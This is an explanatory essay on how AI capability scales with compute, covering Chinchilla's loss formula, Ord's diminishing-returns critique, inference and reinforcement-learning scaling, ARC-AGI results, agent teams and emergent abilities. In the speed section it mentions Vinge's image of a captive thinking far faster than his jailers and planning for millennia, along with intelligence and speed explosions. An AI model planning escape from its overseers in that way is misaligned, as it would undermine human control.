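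The formula also limits how much increasing model size alone can reduce loss. With the corrected constants, an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would still have a loss of 1.89, because adding parameters does not reduce the data term.

### How much a small fall in loss is worth

A tenfold increase in compute lowers Chinchilla's loss by about 3%. Toby Ord argues that returns this poor should count against scaling, and that the famous graphs obscure them. Both axes are logarithmic, and the graphs are cropped so that each line runs from corner to corner, which makes any power law look like steady progress. In Kaplan's graph for compute, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises a millionfold. If we define accuracy as one divided by the loss, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Ord notes that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as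 GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each step brought a visible improvement, which people in most fields would expect from a 70-fold increase in resources.

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reader's response, takes Ord's argument to mean that progress will stall fairly soon unless AI starts to speed up AI research or someone finds a new way to scale.

Ord's arithmetic is correct. With an exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times the compute. Chinchilla's formula makes total loss look even harder to reduce, since no amount of compute could halve a loss of 1.97 when the floor is 1.82. But one can dispute whether total loss is a sensible measure of what spending on compute achieves.

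Most of the loss is unpredictability in the text itself, which no model could remove. By the corrected constants, the rest is proportional to compute to the power −0.178, so halving it takes about 49 times the compute. The 70-fold increases between GPT generations would each have more than halved it, if those models had followed this formula. A factor of 49 is still large, and each halving removes less loss than the one before, but it is far smaller than a factor of a million.

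An average over tokens can also hide large changes. Suppose the fall of 0.053 in the worked example came entirely from one token in every hundred, such as the result of a calculation or the name of a culprit. The surprise at each of those tokens would fall by 5.3, so the model would give the right token about 200 times its previous probability. Real improvements are unlikely to be so concentrated, but the law doesn't predict how they are distributed across tokens.

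A small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in test scores. Chinchilla's loss was 3.5% lower than Gopher's on one collection of web text, but it scored 65.1% on BIG-bench, a varied set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, while Gopher scored 54.4%. The loss comparison may overstate Chinchilla's advantage, since it was trained on four times as much text, which may have included some of the test passages.

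Ord accepts that scaling could still pay off financially despite poor returns in loss, since a system that could do a large share of human work would be worth a thousandfold increase in cost. The response to his series similarly argues that spending $100,000 of compute on answering one query might be worthwhile if it solved an open research problem that $100 of compute could not. Lu (2026) argues in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* that the laws count compute but leave out what each unit costs in practice, so efficiency gains can keep progress worthwhile even as the curve flattens.

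Returns to scale still diminish, and Ord's objection does limit the scaling explanation. Further gains of the same kind require compute to keep multiplying. Most of the increase in compute has come from growth in spending on AI chips, which cannot continue at its present rate for long. But the objection is about the price of scaling, and expensive gains can still come from scale.

### Why loss follows a power law

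Researchers have no agreed explanation for the power laws. The oldest account comes from statistical learning theory, which is where Hoffmann and colleagues got the form of Chinchilla's formula. In this account, a model falls short of perfect prediction because no setting of its parameters is quite right and because limited training doesn't find even the best setting. The theory suggests that in simple cases the first shortfall shrinks as one over the square root of N, and the second as one over the square root of D. The fitted exponents are well below a half, so the theory explains why the formula has these terms but not how fast they shrink. Soumajyoti Sarkar, who also traces the formula to this tradition, notes that researchers treat it as an empirical guess with some structure behind it.

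Other accounts explain the power law by the properties of the text. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares a model to a telescope. A larger model is like a wider aperture, more data is like a longer exposure, and either reveals finer detail. A power law follows if details become less important at the right rate as they get finer. Suppose we rank the patterns in text by how much each improves prediction, and the pattern at rank k contributes in proportion to 1 / k^1.35. If a model has learned the first n patterns, the total contribution of the rest is roughly proportional to 1 / n^0.35. If the number of patterns a model can learn is proportional to its parameters, this gives nearly the exponent that Besiroglu and colleagues found for size.

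That example assumes a rate that a better theory would measure. According to *scaling laws*, an explainer, Cagnetta, Raventós, Ganguli and Wyart did this for the data exponent in 2026, with a formula that predicts it from two measurable statistics of the text. One is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the reader sees more of the preceding text. If this holds up, a different kind of text should have a different exponent, which researchers could calculate before training a model.

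*Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* gives the network a larger role. It divides the loss into three parts, which depend on the network's width, its number of layers and how long it trains. With the best proportions, loss above the floor should fall with model size as N^(−1/3), and with compute as C^(−1/6) when developers increase size and data together. The corrected Chinchilla exponents, 0.35 for size and 0.18 for compute, match these predictions well. The published data exponent of 0.28 would have fitted the theory less well than the corrected 0.37, so a rounding choice and a program that stopped too early could have misled theorists as well as developers.

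These accounts differ on how far the exponents could change. If the exponents come mainly from the text, better data might change them, whereas if they come from how transformers work, a different architecture might. Either way, the exponents are specific to a particular combination of text and method.

### Where the fits go wrong

Besiroglu's correction is one example of a wider problem. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed scaling-law research in *(Mis)Fitting* and found that the choice of formula, training setup and fitting procedure can each change a study's conclusions, including the best number of training tokens per parameter.

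*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the valley method. Researchers usually find the bottom of each valley by fitting a parabola, which is symmetrical. The real valley may not be, because one side comes from the size term and the other from the data term. The paper shows that the parabola puts the lowest point in the wrong place even on artificial data with no noise. On Meta's published data for Llama 3, this bias leads to a model that is too small. The paper estimates that this wastes 6.5% of the training compute, or about $1.4 million, which is a small loss for a run of this size.

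In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) introduced errors into Chinchilla's parameter counts to test which conclusions would still hold. The main results held even with sizable errors, but were most sensitive to systematic ones. For example, adding a constant to every count could make the best ratio of tokens to parameters change with scale instead of staying flat. Kaplan and colleagues made much the same kind of error by leaving embeddings out of their parameter counts.

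A close fit to the available data is also weak evidence that a formula will extrapolate well. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative that keeps Chinchilla's separate exponents but lets size and data interact, as one of Kaplan's formulas did. On one large set of training runs, both formulas explained more than 99% of the variation in loss. But on models larger than those used in the fit, the new formula's prediction error was about a third of Chinchilla's. At the farthest extrapolation tested, their errors were nearly equal.

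Compute is growing faster than the supply of good text, so developers increasingly have to reuse text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with one trillion parameters should be trained on 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on 216 trillion, more than 14 times what Meta used for LLaMA-3 8B. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi et al., 2026) points out that Chinchilla's law assumes no token is used twice.

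Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of training on repeated text. In about 400 training runs, they found that up to four passes over the same text worked almost as well as fresh text. After that, each pass helped less, and eventually extra compute brought no improvement. Lovelace and colleagues describe the same effect by adding an overfitting penalty to the scaling formula. A model overfits when it learns the peculiarities of its training text at the expense of general patterns.

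In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied how much a developer could improve a model with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. With the usual methods, making the model larger or repeating the text more often eventually caused overfitting. They then raised weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training, to about 30 times its standard strength. With this change, performance kept improving as models grew, and the improvement again followed a power law.

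This result bears on whether scale alone is enough. Once text ran short, making models larger without changing the method stopped helping, and changing the method made size useful again. The change was a modest adjustment to an existing setting, but someone had to find it, and nothing in the original scaling law pointed to it.

### What the law holds fixed

A scaling law describes one way of training on one kind of data. Some conclusions do carry over to other data: Hoffmann and colleagues found nearly the same balance between size and data when they repeated their analysis on web pages and on computer code. But Ardalani, Kang and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models on 23 versions of a dataset and found that removing duplicates, filtering out poor text and rewriting passages with a language model all changed the law (*How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*,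 2026). A developer who cleans up the data or changes the training procedure therefore needs a new fit. Frontier companies change both from one generation to the next, so a law fitted to the last model predicts what the old method would do at a larger size.

The law also predicts an average over all the text in the test set. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) compares improvement in this average to economic growth, which can raise average income while widening inequality. It proposes tracking the ratio of a model's errors on two kinds of text as compute grows, to show whether a weak area is catching up or falling further behind. Gains in test scores can be uneven too. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but did worse on college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic.

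Finally, the formula predicts a model's loss but not its abilities. In 2022, a developer with the correct constants could have predicted that ten times Chinchilla's compute would lower the loss to about 1.92, but would have had to train the model to find out what it could do.

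## Speed: faster thinking, longer thinking and more copies

Scaling laws describe the compute used to train a model, but faster computers also change what a developer can do with an existing model. If a chip becomes ten times as fast, a model that took ten minutes to write a proof can write the same proof in one minute. It could instead spend the full ten minutes and write ten times as much reasoning before it answers, or ten copies of it could work on the proof together. People call all three speed, but they have very different effects on which problems the model can solve.

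### A dog's mind at high speed

The best-known argument that speed alone is not enough comes from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected machines to surpass people within about thirty years. He called a mind like ours that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity", and something beyond that "strong superhumanity". To show the difference, he asked whether a vastly sped-up dog's mind would gain any human insight from "a thousand years of doggy living".

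Spelled out, the argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Running a mind faster gives it the same thoughts sooner.
2. A dog that thought in its usual way for a thousand years would not reach human insight.
3. So running a dog's mind faster would not give it human insight.
4. A human mind stands to a strongly superhuman one roughly as a dog's mind stands to ours.
5. So running a human mind faster would not make it strongly superhuman.

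Vinge only implies the last two steps. The first premise is close to a definition, and computers satisfy it: the same program with the same input gives the same output on a faster chip. The second is an intuition, though a hard one to doubt. With roughly half a billion dogs alive, the world gets through about a thousand dog-years every minute, and none of them has yet produced an insight of the kind Vinge meant. (Those dogs can't build on one another's thoughts, so this is not quite the same experiment.)

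The fourth premise is much easier to dispute. People with much the same brains went from stone tools to chip factories in some ten thousand years, because they could write down what they learned and use it to make better tools. Dogs made no comparable progress in that time. If the ability to accumulate knowledge is what separates us from dogs, a very fast human mind might achieve a great deal, and the analogy would understate how much speed helps it.

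Vinge thought that speed alone could be dangerous. A captive who thinks a million times faster than his jailers has about 19,000 years to plan for each week of theirs. Vinge added that running a dog's mind fast might give a different result if someone "cleverly rewired" it first. AI developers do something similar when they use faster chips to train a larger network. The model's abilities then change because the network is larger, and the faster chips make that size affordable.

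The philosopher Nick Bostrom later made the same distinction in different terms in *Superintelligence* (2014). He distinguished speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human mind can do but much faster, from quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. He also described collective superintelligence, which is made up of many lesser minds working together.

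The philosopher David Chalmers applies the distinction to runaway growth in *The Singularity* (2010). He separates an intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a more intelligent successor, from a speed explosion, in which each designs a faster one. He treats the two as logically independent, and he does not count an increase in speed alone as an increase in intelligence.

In a simple model of the speed explosion, designers need two years of thinking time to double computer speed, and the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the third takes six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, after which speed would be infinite. Chalmers points out that physics rules out infinite speed. A more practical obstacle is that chips also have to be built and tested. If that adds six months to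 every round that nobody can shorten, twenty doublings take at least ten years.

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, pointed out in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that if a simulated society and its whole environment run faster together, nobody inside notices any difference. Speed is an advantage only relative to something that hasn't sped up, such as a rival, a deadline or the physical world. A mind that runs faster than the world around it can think for longer before it has to act, so the benefit of speed depends on what the mind can do with longer thinking.

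### Whether enough time and memory can reach anything

One reply to Vinge is that a general thinker with unlimited time could work out anything. Bostrom (1997) gave a playful version in *Genius dogs*, a mailing-list message. A person with enough scrap paper, time and patience can carry out any computation by following written instructions. This makes a person a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. If a superintelligent mind is a computation, a sped-up person with the right instructions could carry it out.

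Bostrom describes a way that even dogs could run an intelligent program. Trainers would teach twenty poodles to respond to coloured lights by pushing with a paw, and each push would carry out one elementary step of a computation. They would then copy the dogs' minds into a very fast computer and give them the steps of the program. All twenty would do each step, and the majority answer would count, to correct for the mistakes dogs make when bored.

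If the program exists, the kennel would give genius-level answers. But the dogs would be doing the work of transistors, and no dog would understand anything it helped to compute. The intelligence comes from the program, which a person supplies in the recipe. Bostrom's example shows that a simple mind can run any method someone gives it, which is compatible with Vinge's doubt that such a mind would ever find the method by itself.

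Finding a program by trial and error is hopeless, however fast the search runs. A program of 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 characters of text, is one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs, a number with 302 digits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, so a search that runs twice as fast can only cover programs one bit longer in the same time. Trammell (2026) makes the same point about AI research in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. If each parameter of a ten-trillion-parameter model were a single bit, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models, and no quantity of chips could try them all and pick the best.

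People don't search like this, and neither does the training of a neural network. A mathematician drops lines of attack that look unpromising, and a training procedure computes which way to move each parameter to reduce the loss. Good guidance can make an impossible search easy. So the reply to Vinge may hold for a thinker that can improve its own guidance and fail for one that can't. (Chalmers makes a similar condition central to his own argument, which requires the method that built one level of AI to be extendible to the next.)

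### What a doubling of search buys in chess

Chess engines show how speed and guidance trade off, because both have improved for decades on a task with an exact measure of strength. An engine looks ahead through its possible moves, the opponent's replies and so on until it runs out of time. It then uses an evaluation function to estimate how good each final position is, and works backwards to the best first move. A faster computer lets the engine look further ahead, while a better evaluation function makes its estimates more accurate.

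A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead (two by each side) means examining 35⁴, or 1.5 million, sequences. Looking eight moves ahead means examining more than two trillion. An engine with unlimited speed would need no chess knowledge beyond the rules, since it could follow every game to its end. But a computer that had examined a billion sequences per second since the Big Bang would have covered only about 17 moves. At 35 choices per move, making a computer a million times as fast lets it look less than four moves further ahead in the same time.

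Real chess engines skip lines that a sensible opponent would never allow. In the best case, looking one move further ahead still multiplies the computation, but by about 6 (the square root of 35) instead of 35.

In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs measured how much searching deeper improved his chess machine Belle by having it play versions of itself that searched to different depths. Chess strength is measured in Elo points, and a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%. Searching five moves deep instead of four raised Belle's rating by more than 300 points, while going from eight to nine added only about 120. If each extra move takes six times the work, or 2.6 doublings, the gain from doubling the speed fell from about 130 points to under 50.

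Better evaluation produced similar gains without faster hardware. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to the leading free engine to judge positions, which it had previously done using handwritten rules. In their tests the new version was 80 to 100 Elo points stronger, although it examined fewer positions per second. At the rate of improvement per doubling that Belle had reached, a similar gain would take about two doublings of speed.

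DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, relied much more on judgement. In a 1,000-game match published in 2018, it examined about 60,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Its better judgement more than made up for a thousandfold disadvantage in search speed, which is about ten doublings.

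The comparison is somewhat generous to AlphaZero. Its network did far more arithmetic per position than Stockfish's rules did, on special hardware, and it had needed thousands of chips to generate its practice games. AlphaZero still relied heavily on compute, but more for training and evaluation than for raw search. DeepMind later took this further with a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays without looking ahead. It reached a rating of about 2,900 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster strength. It had learned by imitating Stockfish's evaluations of millions of games, so its quick evaluations drew on the results of Stockfish's slower search.

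Go has around 250 legal moves per position, and searching deeper, as chess programs did, never produced a program that could beat the best players. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat them in 2016 by combining search with learned judgement.

According to Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, one study of board games and another covering several kinds of AI both found that matching the gain from 100 times the training compute takes about 1,000 times the inference compute. Thinking longer can therefore substitute for more training, but the required increase in inference compute is larger than the increase in training compute it replaces, and the difference widens as the increases get larger.

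### Longer reasoning in language models

A language model uses about two FLOP of inference compute per parameter for every token it reads or writes. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 6 × 10¹³ FLOP to write a 300-token answer. If it first writes 30,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about 100 times as much.

The extra tokens help because a transformer does a fixed number of consecutive calculation steps, one per layer, before it produces each token, and a long multiplication needs more steps than that. The model can take as many steps as it has room for by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, as a person does on paper.

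Developers can also use the compute for repeated attempts. If a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, 100 independent attempts give it a 63% chance of solving it at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). This requires some way to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. It doesn't help with problems the model never solves, and it amounts to brute force when the success rate is as low as one in a billion.

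Before late 2024, long reasoning brought limited gains. A base model imitates the text it learned from, and published solutions seldom show the author making a mistake, noticing it and starting again. When the model makes a mistake early, it tends to continue as if the mistake were correct, so more tokens only make the wrong answer longer.

Reinforcement learning changed this. Usually, the model attempts each of many problems several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the text of successful attempts more likely. Attempts in which the model checks its work or tries another approach succeed more often, so these habits become more common. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way, its score on AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, rose from 16% to 71%, and its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. *The Art of Scaling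 Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this training used 3.75% as much compute as the model's pretraining.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord argues that most of the improvement from this kind of training came from the longer reasoning it made possible. He compares Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. At the same number of tokens, the reasoning model was only slightly better. But it could productively use about 30 times as many tokens, and the extra tokens accounted for most of its lead. Its score on AIME problems rose linearly with the logarithm of the tokens it used, at a rate that would take it from 20% to 80% with 100 times the inference compute. OpenAI's o1 improved at almost the same rate.

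Most of the gain required both the training and the extra compute. Giving Sonnet 3.6 more time without the training would have helped little, and training it to reason but keeping its answers short would have helped only a little more. The sufficiency reading fails for this step if "more scale" means more inference compute for the old model. The causal reading holds up fairly well, since most of the gain disappears without the extra tokens.

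### The ARC-AGI tests

ARC-AGI is a useful test of this because larger models did poorly on it for years. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy. Chollet made every puzzle different so that memorised answers would help little.

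ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, reports these scores on the first version:

| System | Year | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% | – |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 10% | under $1 |
| o3 preview, lower compute | 2024 | 76% | about $200 |
| o3 preview, 172 times the compute | 2024 | 88% | tens of thousands of dollars |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 98% | $0.52 |

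GPT-4.5, the largest model OpenAI had released, scored 10% on the ARC puzzles. A few months earlier, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 76%. In its higher-compute setting, the preview made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, using 172 times as much compute to gain only 12 percentage points. OpenAI had included public ARC puzzles in the preview's training data. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version and scored about 53% at its medium setting.

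OpenAI has not published o3's size, so a larger base model may partly explain the results in the table. In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research ran a better-controlled test that left the model unchanged. He had GPT-4o write around 8,000 short programs for each puzzle, ran them on the worked examples, and kept those that gave the right grids. With carefully designed prompts and a round of corrections, this method scored about 43%, against 5% for GPT-4o answering directly. It worked because the examples in each puzzle allow a quick check of every guess, which isn't possible for most problems outside such tests.

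Ord finds that the scores of OpenAI model families on ARC-AGI-1 rise with inference compute at roughly the rate he saw in mathematics, from 20% to 80% for 100 times the compute. After that, the biggest change was in price. Some fourteen months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than the cheaper setting of the o3 preview at about a 400th of the cost.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles that often combine several rules. Models without long reasoning scored about zero, and o3 scored about 3%. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that uses a lot of inference compute, had reached 85%.

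ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal. People can finish all of the games. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects the model to the games. Astra scored 99.9% the same day on another harness, which had features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. Changing the harness thus added 37 points with no change to the model's parameters. The published scores don't show how much of the rise from 0.5% came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning.

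### How reinforcement learning scales

Since reinforcement learning is what made longer reasoning pay off, it matters whether more of it keeps helping. Kaplan-style power laws fit pretraining, but Khatri and colleagues found that an S-shaped curve fitted reinforcement learning better:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, M is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

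This example uses a starting success rate of 0.30, a ceiling of 0.61, a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for an hour) and B = 1. The ceiling is the one Khatri and colleagues found for their best method, and the other values are illustrative. The success rate is 0.455 after 2,000 GPU-hours, 0.58 after 20,000 and 0.607 after 200,000. The second tenfold increase uses ten times as much additional compute as the first and gains about a fifth as much.

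The researchers used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to see which design choices change the ceiling and which only change how quickly training reaches it. Most of the popular tricks affected only the speed, but a few raised the ceiling. One of these was calculating the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers, which made the software that generates the attempts and the software that learns from them agree more closely. This raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. By the fitted curve, no amount of added compute would have taken a model past 0.52 without that fix.

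Larger models also had higher performance limits. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated with these results, a much larger model with 16 expert sub-networks used a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute to match and then pass the study's 8-billion-parameter model. Model size therefore still matters for reasoning, partly because it determines how much later training can achieve.

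The forecasts were accurate over a short range. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the second 50,000. That is extrapolation by a factor of two, whereas Chinchilla's designers extrapolated by a factor of nearly 200. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that predictions up to twice the compute were highly reliable in mathematics but less so in coding and planning. It also notes that most training runs stop long before the plateau, and that over this range a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as the curve. Any estimate of the ceiling is therefore largely an inference.

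Ord estimates much lower returns at the frontier. From charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3, he calculates that it takes 10,000 times the reinforcement-learning compute to match the gain from 100 times the inference compute. A 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, roughly the gap between successive GPT generations up to GPT-4, gives about the same gain as 1,000 times the inference compute, so he concludes that matching it would take about a million times the reinforcement-learning compute.

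Companies could afford to scale up reinforcement learning at first, despite such returns, because they had been spending almost nothing on it. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost by about 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, as a chart from xAI suggested for Grok 4 in 2025, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5 (from 2 units to 11). In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning before further increases became too expensive.

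His figures rest on a few charts from one company, mostly for one mathematics contest. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees with him that inference is often cheaper for tasks a model can already solve with more time. But it considers the evidence on reinforcement learning thin and suspects that the methods have become much more efficient since o1 and o3. It also points out that reinforcement learning enables some tasks that no amount of extra thinking had made possible. Comparing slopes on a contest that the model can partly solve from the start does not capture such gains.

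Ord also concluded that the industry might be losing its ability to turn compute into intelligence rather than more thinking time. This assumed that pretraining had stalled, but the steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 suggests that pretraining could still produce gains.

### More copies at once

Once a developer has trained a model, running another copy requires only more chips. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year for a decade, developers could run ten billion copies for each one they can run today. Copies can work as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks by themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents working together had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. The agents did about a hundred years of work in total.

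The futurist Ramez Naam argued in October 2026 that running large numbers of agents increases speed much more readily than intelligence. A thousand copies can solve a thousand separate problems about a thousand times as fast as one copy. He finds that on a single hard problem, the gains from further copies usually shrink quickly and may stop.

Naam ranks the possible returns by how much input it takes to double the output. This takes twice the input if output grows in proportion to input, 4 times if output grows as the input to the power 0.5, 32 times if the exponent is 0.2, and 1,024 times if it is 0.1. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount of output. In his reading, the clearest evidence from larger teams shows returns that are logarithmic or worse.

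One of his figures comes from OpenAI's own research, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold while the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold, which gives an exponent of about 0.1. This is weak evidence about teamwork between agents, because experiments also need chips, and a chip shortage would produce the same result. Some of the extra tokens also probably went into longer reasoning by single agents.

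Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* provides more direct evidence. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, going from one agent to ten produced the biggest gain. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. This is consistent with extra agents mainly producing the same result sooner.

Noam Brown, who works on teams of agents at OpenAI, was similarly modest about their role in the Navier–Stokes result. He credited the power of the underlying model and said, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent". He thought 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well as 10,000, but OpenAI had not tested this because of the cost.

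Economists describe this kind of crowding with a number λ, where N workers sharing a task work N^λ times as fast as one. Ord estimates λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for teams of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as for human teams. If this also held for the model behind the Navier–Stokes result, 10,000 agents would have worked between 100 and 630 times as fast as one. A single agent would then have needed between one and six years, assuming it could have kept track of its work for that long.

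That assumption may matter a lot, because a model can attend to only so much text at once. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* reports that Anthropic's multi-agent research tool uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent, which accounts for much of its advantage. A single agent often could not use that many tokens well, since long texts overload or confuse it. Splitting the work between several copies gives each a shorter text to handle, so together they can think for longer.

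Some evidence suggests that teams of agents can also do things that single agents can't. In September 2026, researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, found that teams scored higher on some benchmarks than single agents with plenty of time and computing resources, and that only a team finished one of the tasks. The result covers a few cases, as Understanding AI cautions, but it contradicts the view that teams just save time. Companies have only recently started to train models for teamwork. According to Brown, earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. Better training may therefore raise λ.

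Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, more so than members of a human team. One hundred attempts turn a 1% chance of success into a 63% chance only if the attempts are independent. If every copy fails for the same reason, more attempts don't help. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But copies can start with identical knowledge and share their notes without years of schooling, and Trammell thinks developers could eventually make them more varied than any human team.

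More communication doesn't always help either. *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, an article in the Croatian magazine Mreža, describes an experiment by researchers linked to the Japanese company NTT and Harvard University. Each agent saw part of a national flag, and the group had to agree on the country. Groups of sixteen did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence between them, and larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed one another's guesses. The best number surely depends on the task and on how the agents communicate.

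These numbers matter most in forecasts of AI research done by AI. Running more agents doesn't make each one smarter, but if it speeds up research, the next model may be smarter. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a model in which twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, and the resulting progress probably outpaces the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Another 2026 model that Naam discusses assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, which is more than proportional. The gains in his evidence from agent teams fall far short of both assumptions, though most of that evidence measures performance on set problems over hours, not research over months.

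Trammell's objection applies even if the agents cooperate perfectly, because some work has to happen in order. Each of the thousands of steps in a training run starts from the result of the last, and researchers can't plan the next experiment until they have seen the outcome of the current one. Similarly, no number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes. He therefore adds a limit on how many researchers a field can use at once, which rises only as tools for dividing and combining the work improve.

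Nobody has measured that limit for AI research. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed period to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording the group size at which extra agents start to repeat one another's work.

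## How smooth improvement can produce new abilities

As models grow, their loss can fall smoothly while their score on a particular task stays at the level of guessing before it starts to climb. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper concluded that nobody could predict these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, because extending their flat scores would miss the later rise.

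One example is MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%, and the versions of Gopher and Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters did no better than that. The full-size Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, scored 60.0%, and the full-size Chinchilla, with 70 billion, scored 67.6%. Another example is TruthfulQA, a set of questions meant to elicit common falsehoods. Gopher models with up to 7 billion parameters did no better than chance, while the one with 280 billion scored more than 20% above chance.

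These scores don't show that the change was sudden. DeepMind trained no Gopher model between 7 and 280 billion parameters, and the 280-billion model took about 43 times as much compute as the 7-billion one, so the scores may have climbed steadily across that gap. But the small models' scores gave no indication of how the large ones would perform. Knowing the type of task was little help in predicting this either. Wei and colleagues sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench by hand and found no clear pattern in which ones were emergent. A relatively low share of the arithmetic and mathematics tasks were emergent, even though some of the earliest examples had come from arithmetic.

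### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose the right answer is 30 tokens long, and the model gets credit only if every token is right. If it gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p³⁰.

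| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens out of 30 | Answers fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

Raising a model's accuracy per token from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the number of mistakes but barely changes the share of answers that are fully correct. A further rise to 0.99 increases that share from 4% to 74%. A researcher who looked only at fully correct answers would see a model that couldn't do the task and then could, although its accuracy per token had been improving all along.

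The same calculation connects the score to loss. The probability of a correct token is e^(−loss), so the probability of a fully correct answer is e^(−30 × loss). The score therefore stays near zero while 30 times the loss is well above 1, and rises quickly as that product falls below 1. No change in how the loss falls is needed to produce the jump. (Real mistakes aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the formula gives curves of the same shape as the published ones.)

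A small test exaggerates the effect. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, so it appears to have no ability. Testing only a few model sizes, as with Gopher, also exaggerates the effect.

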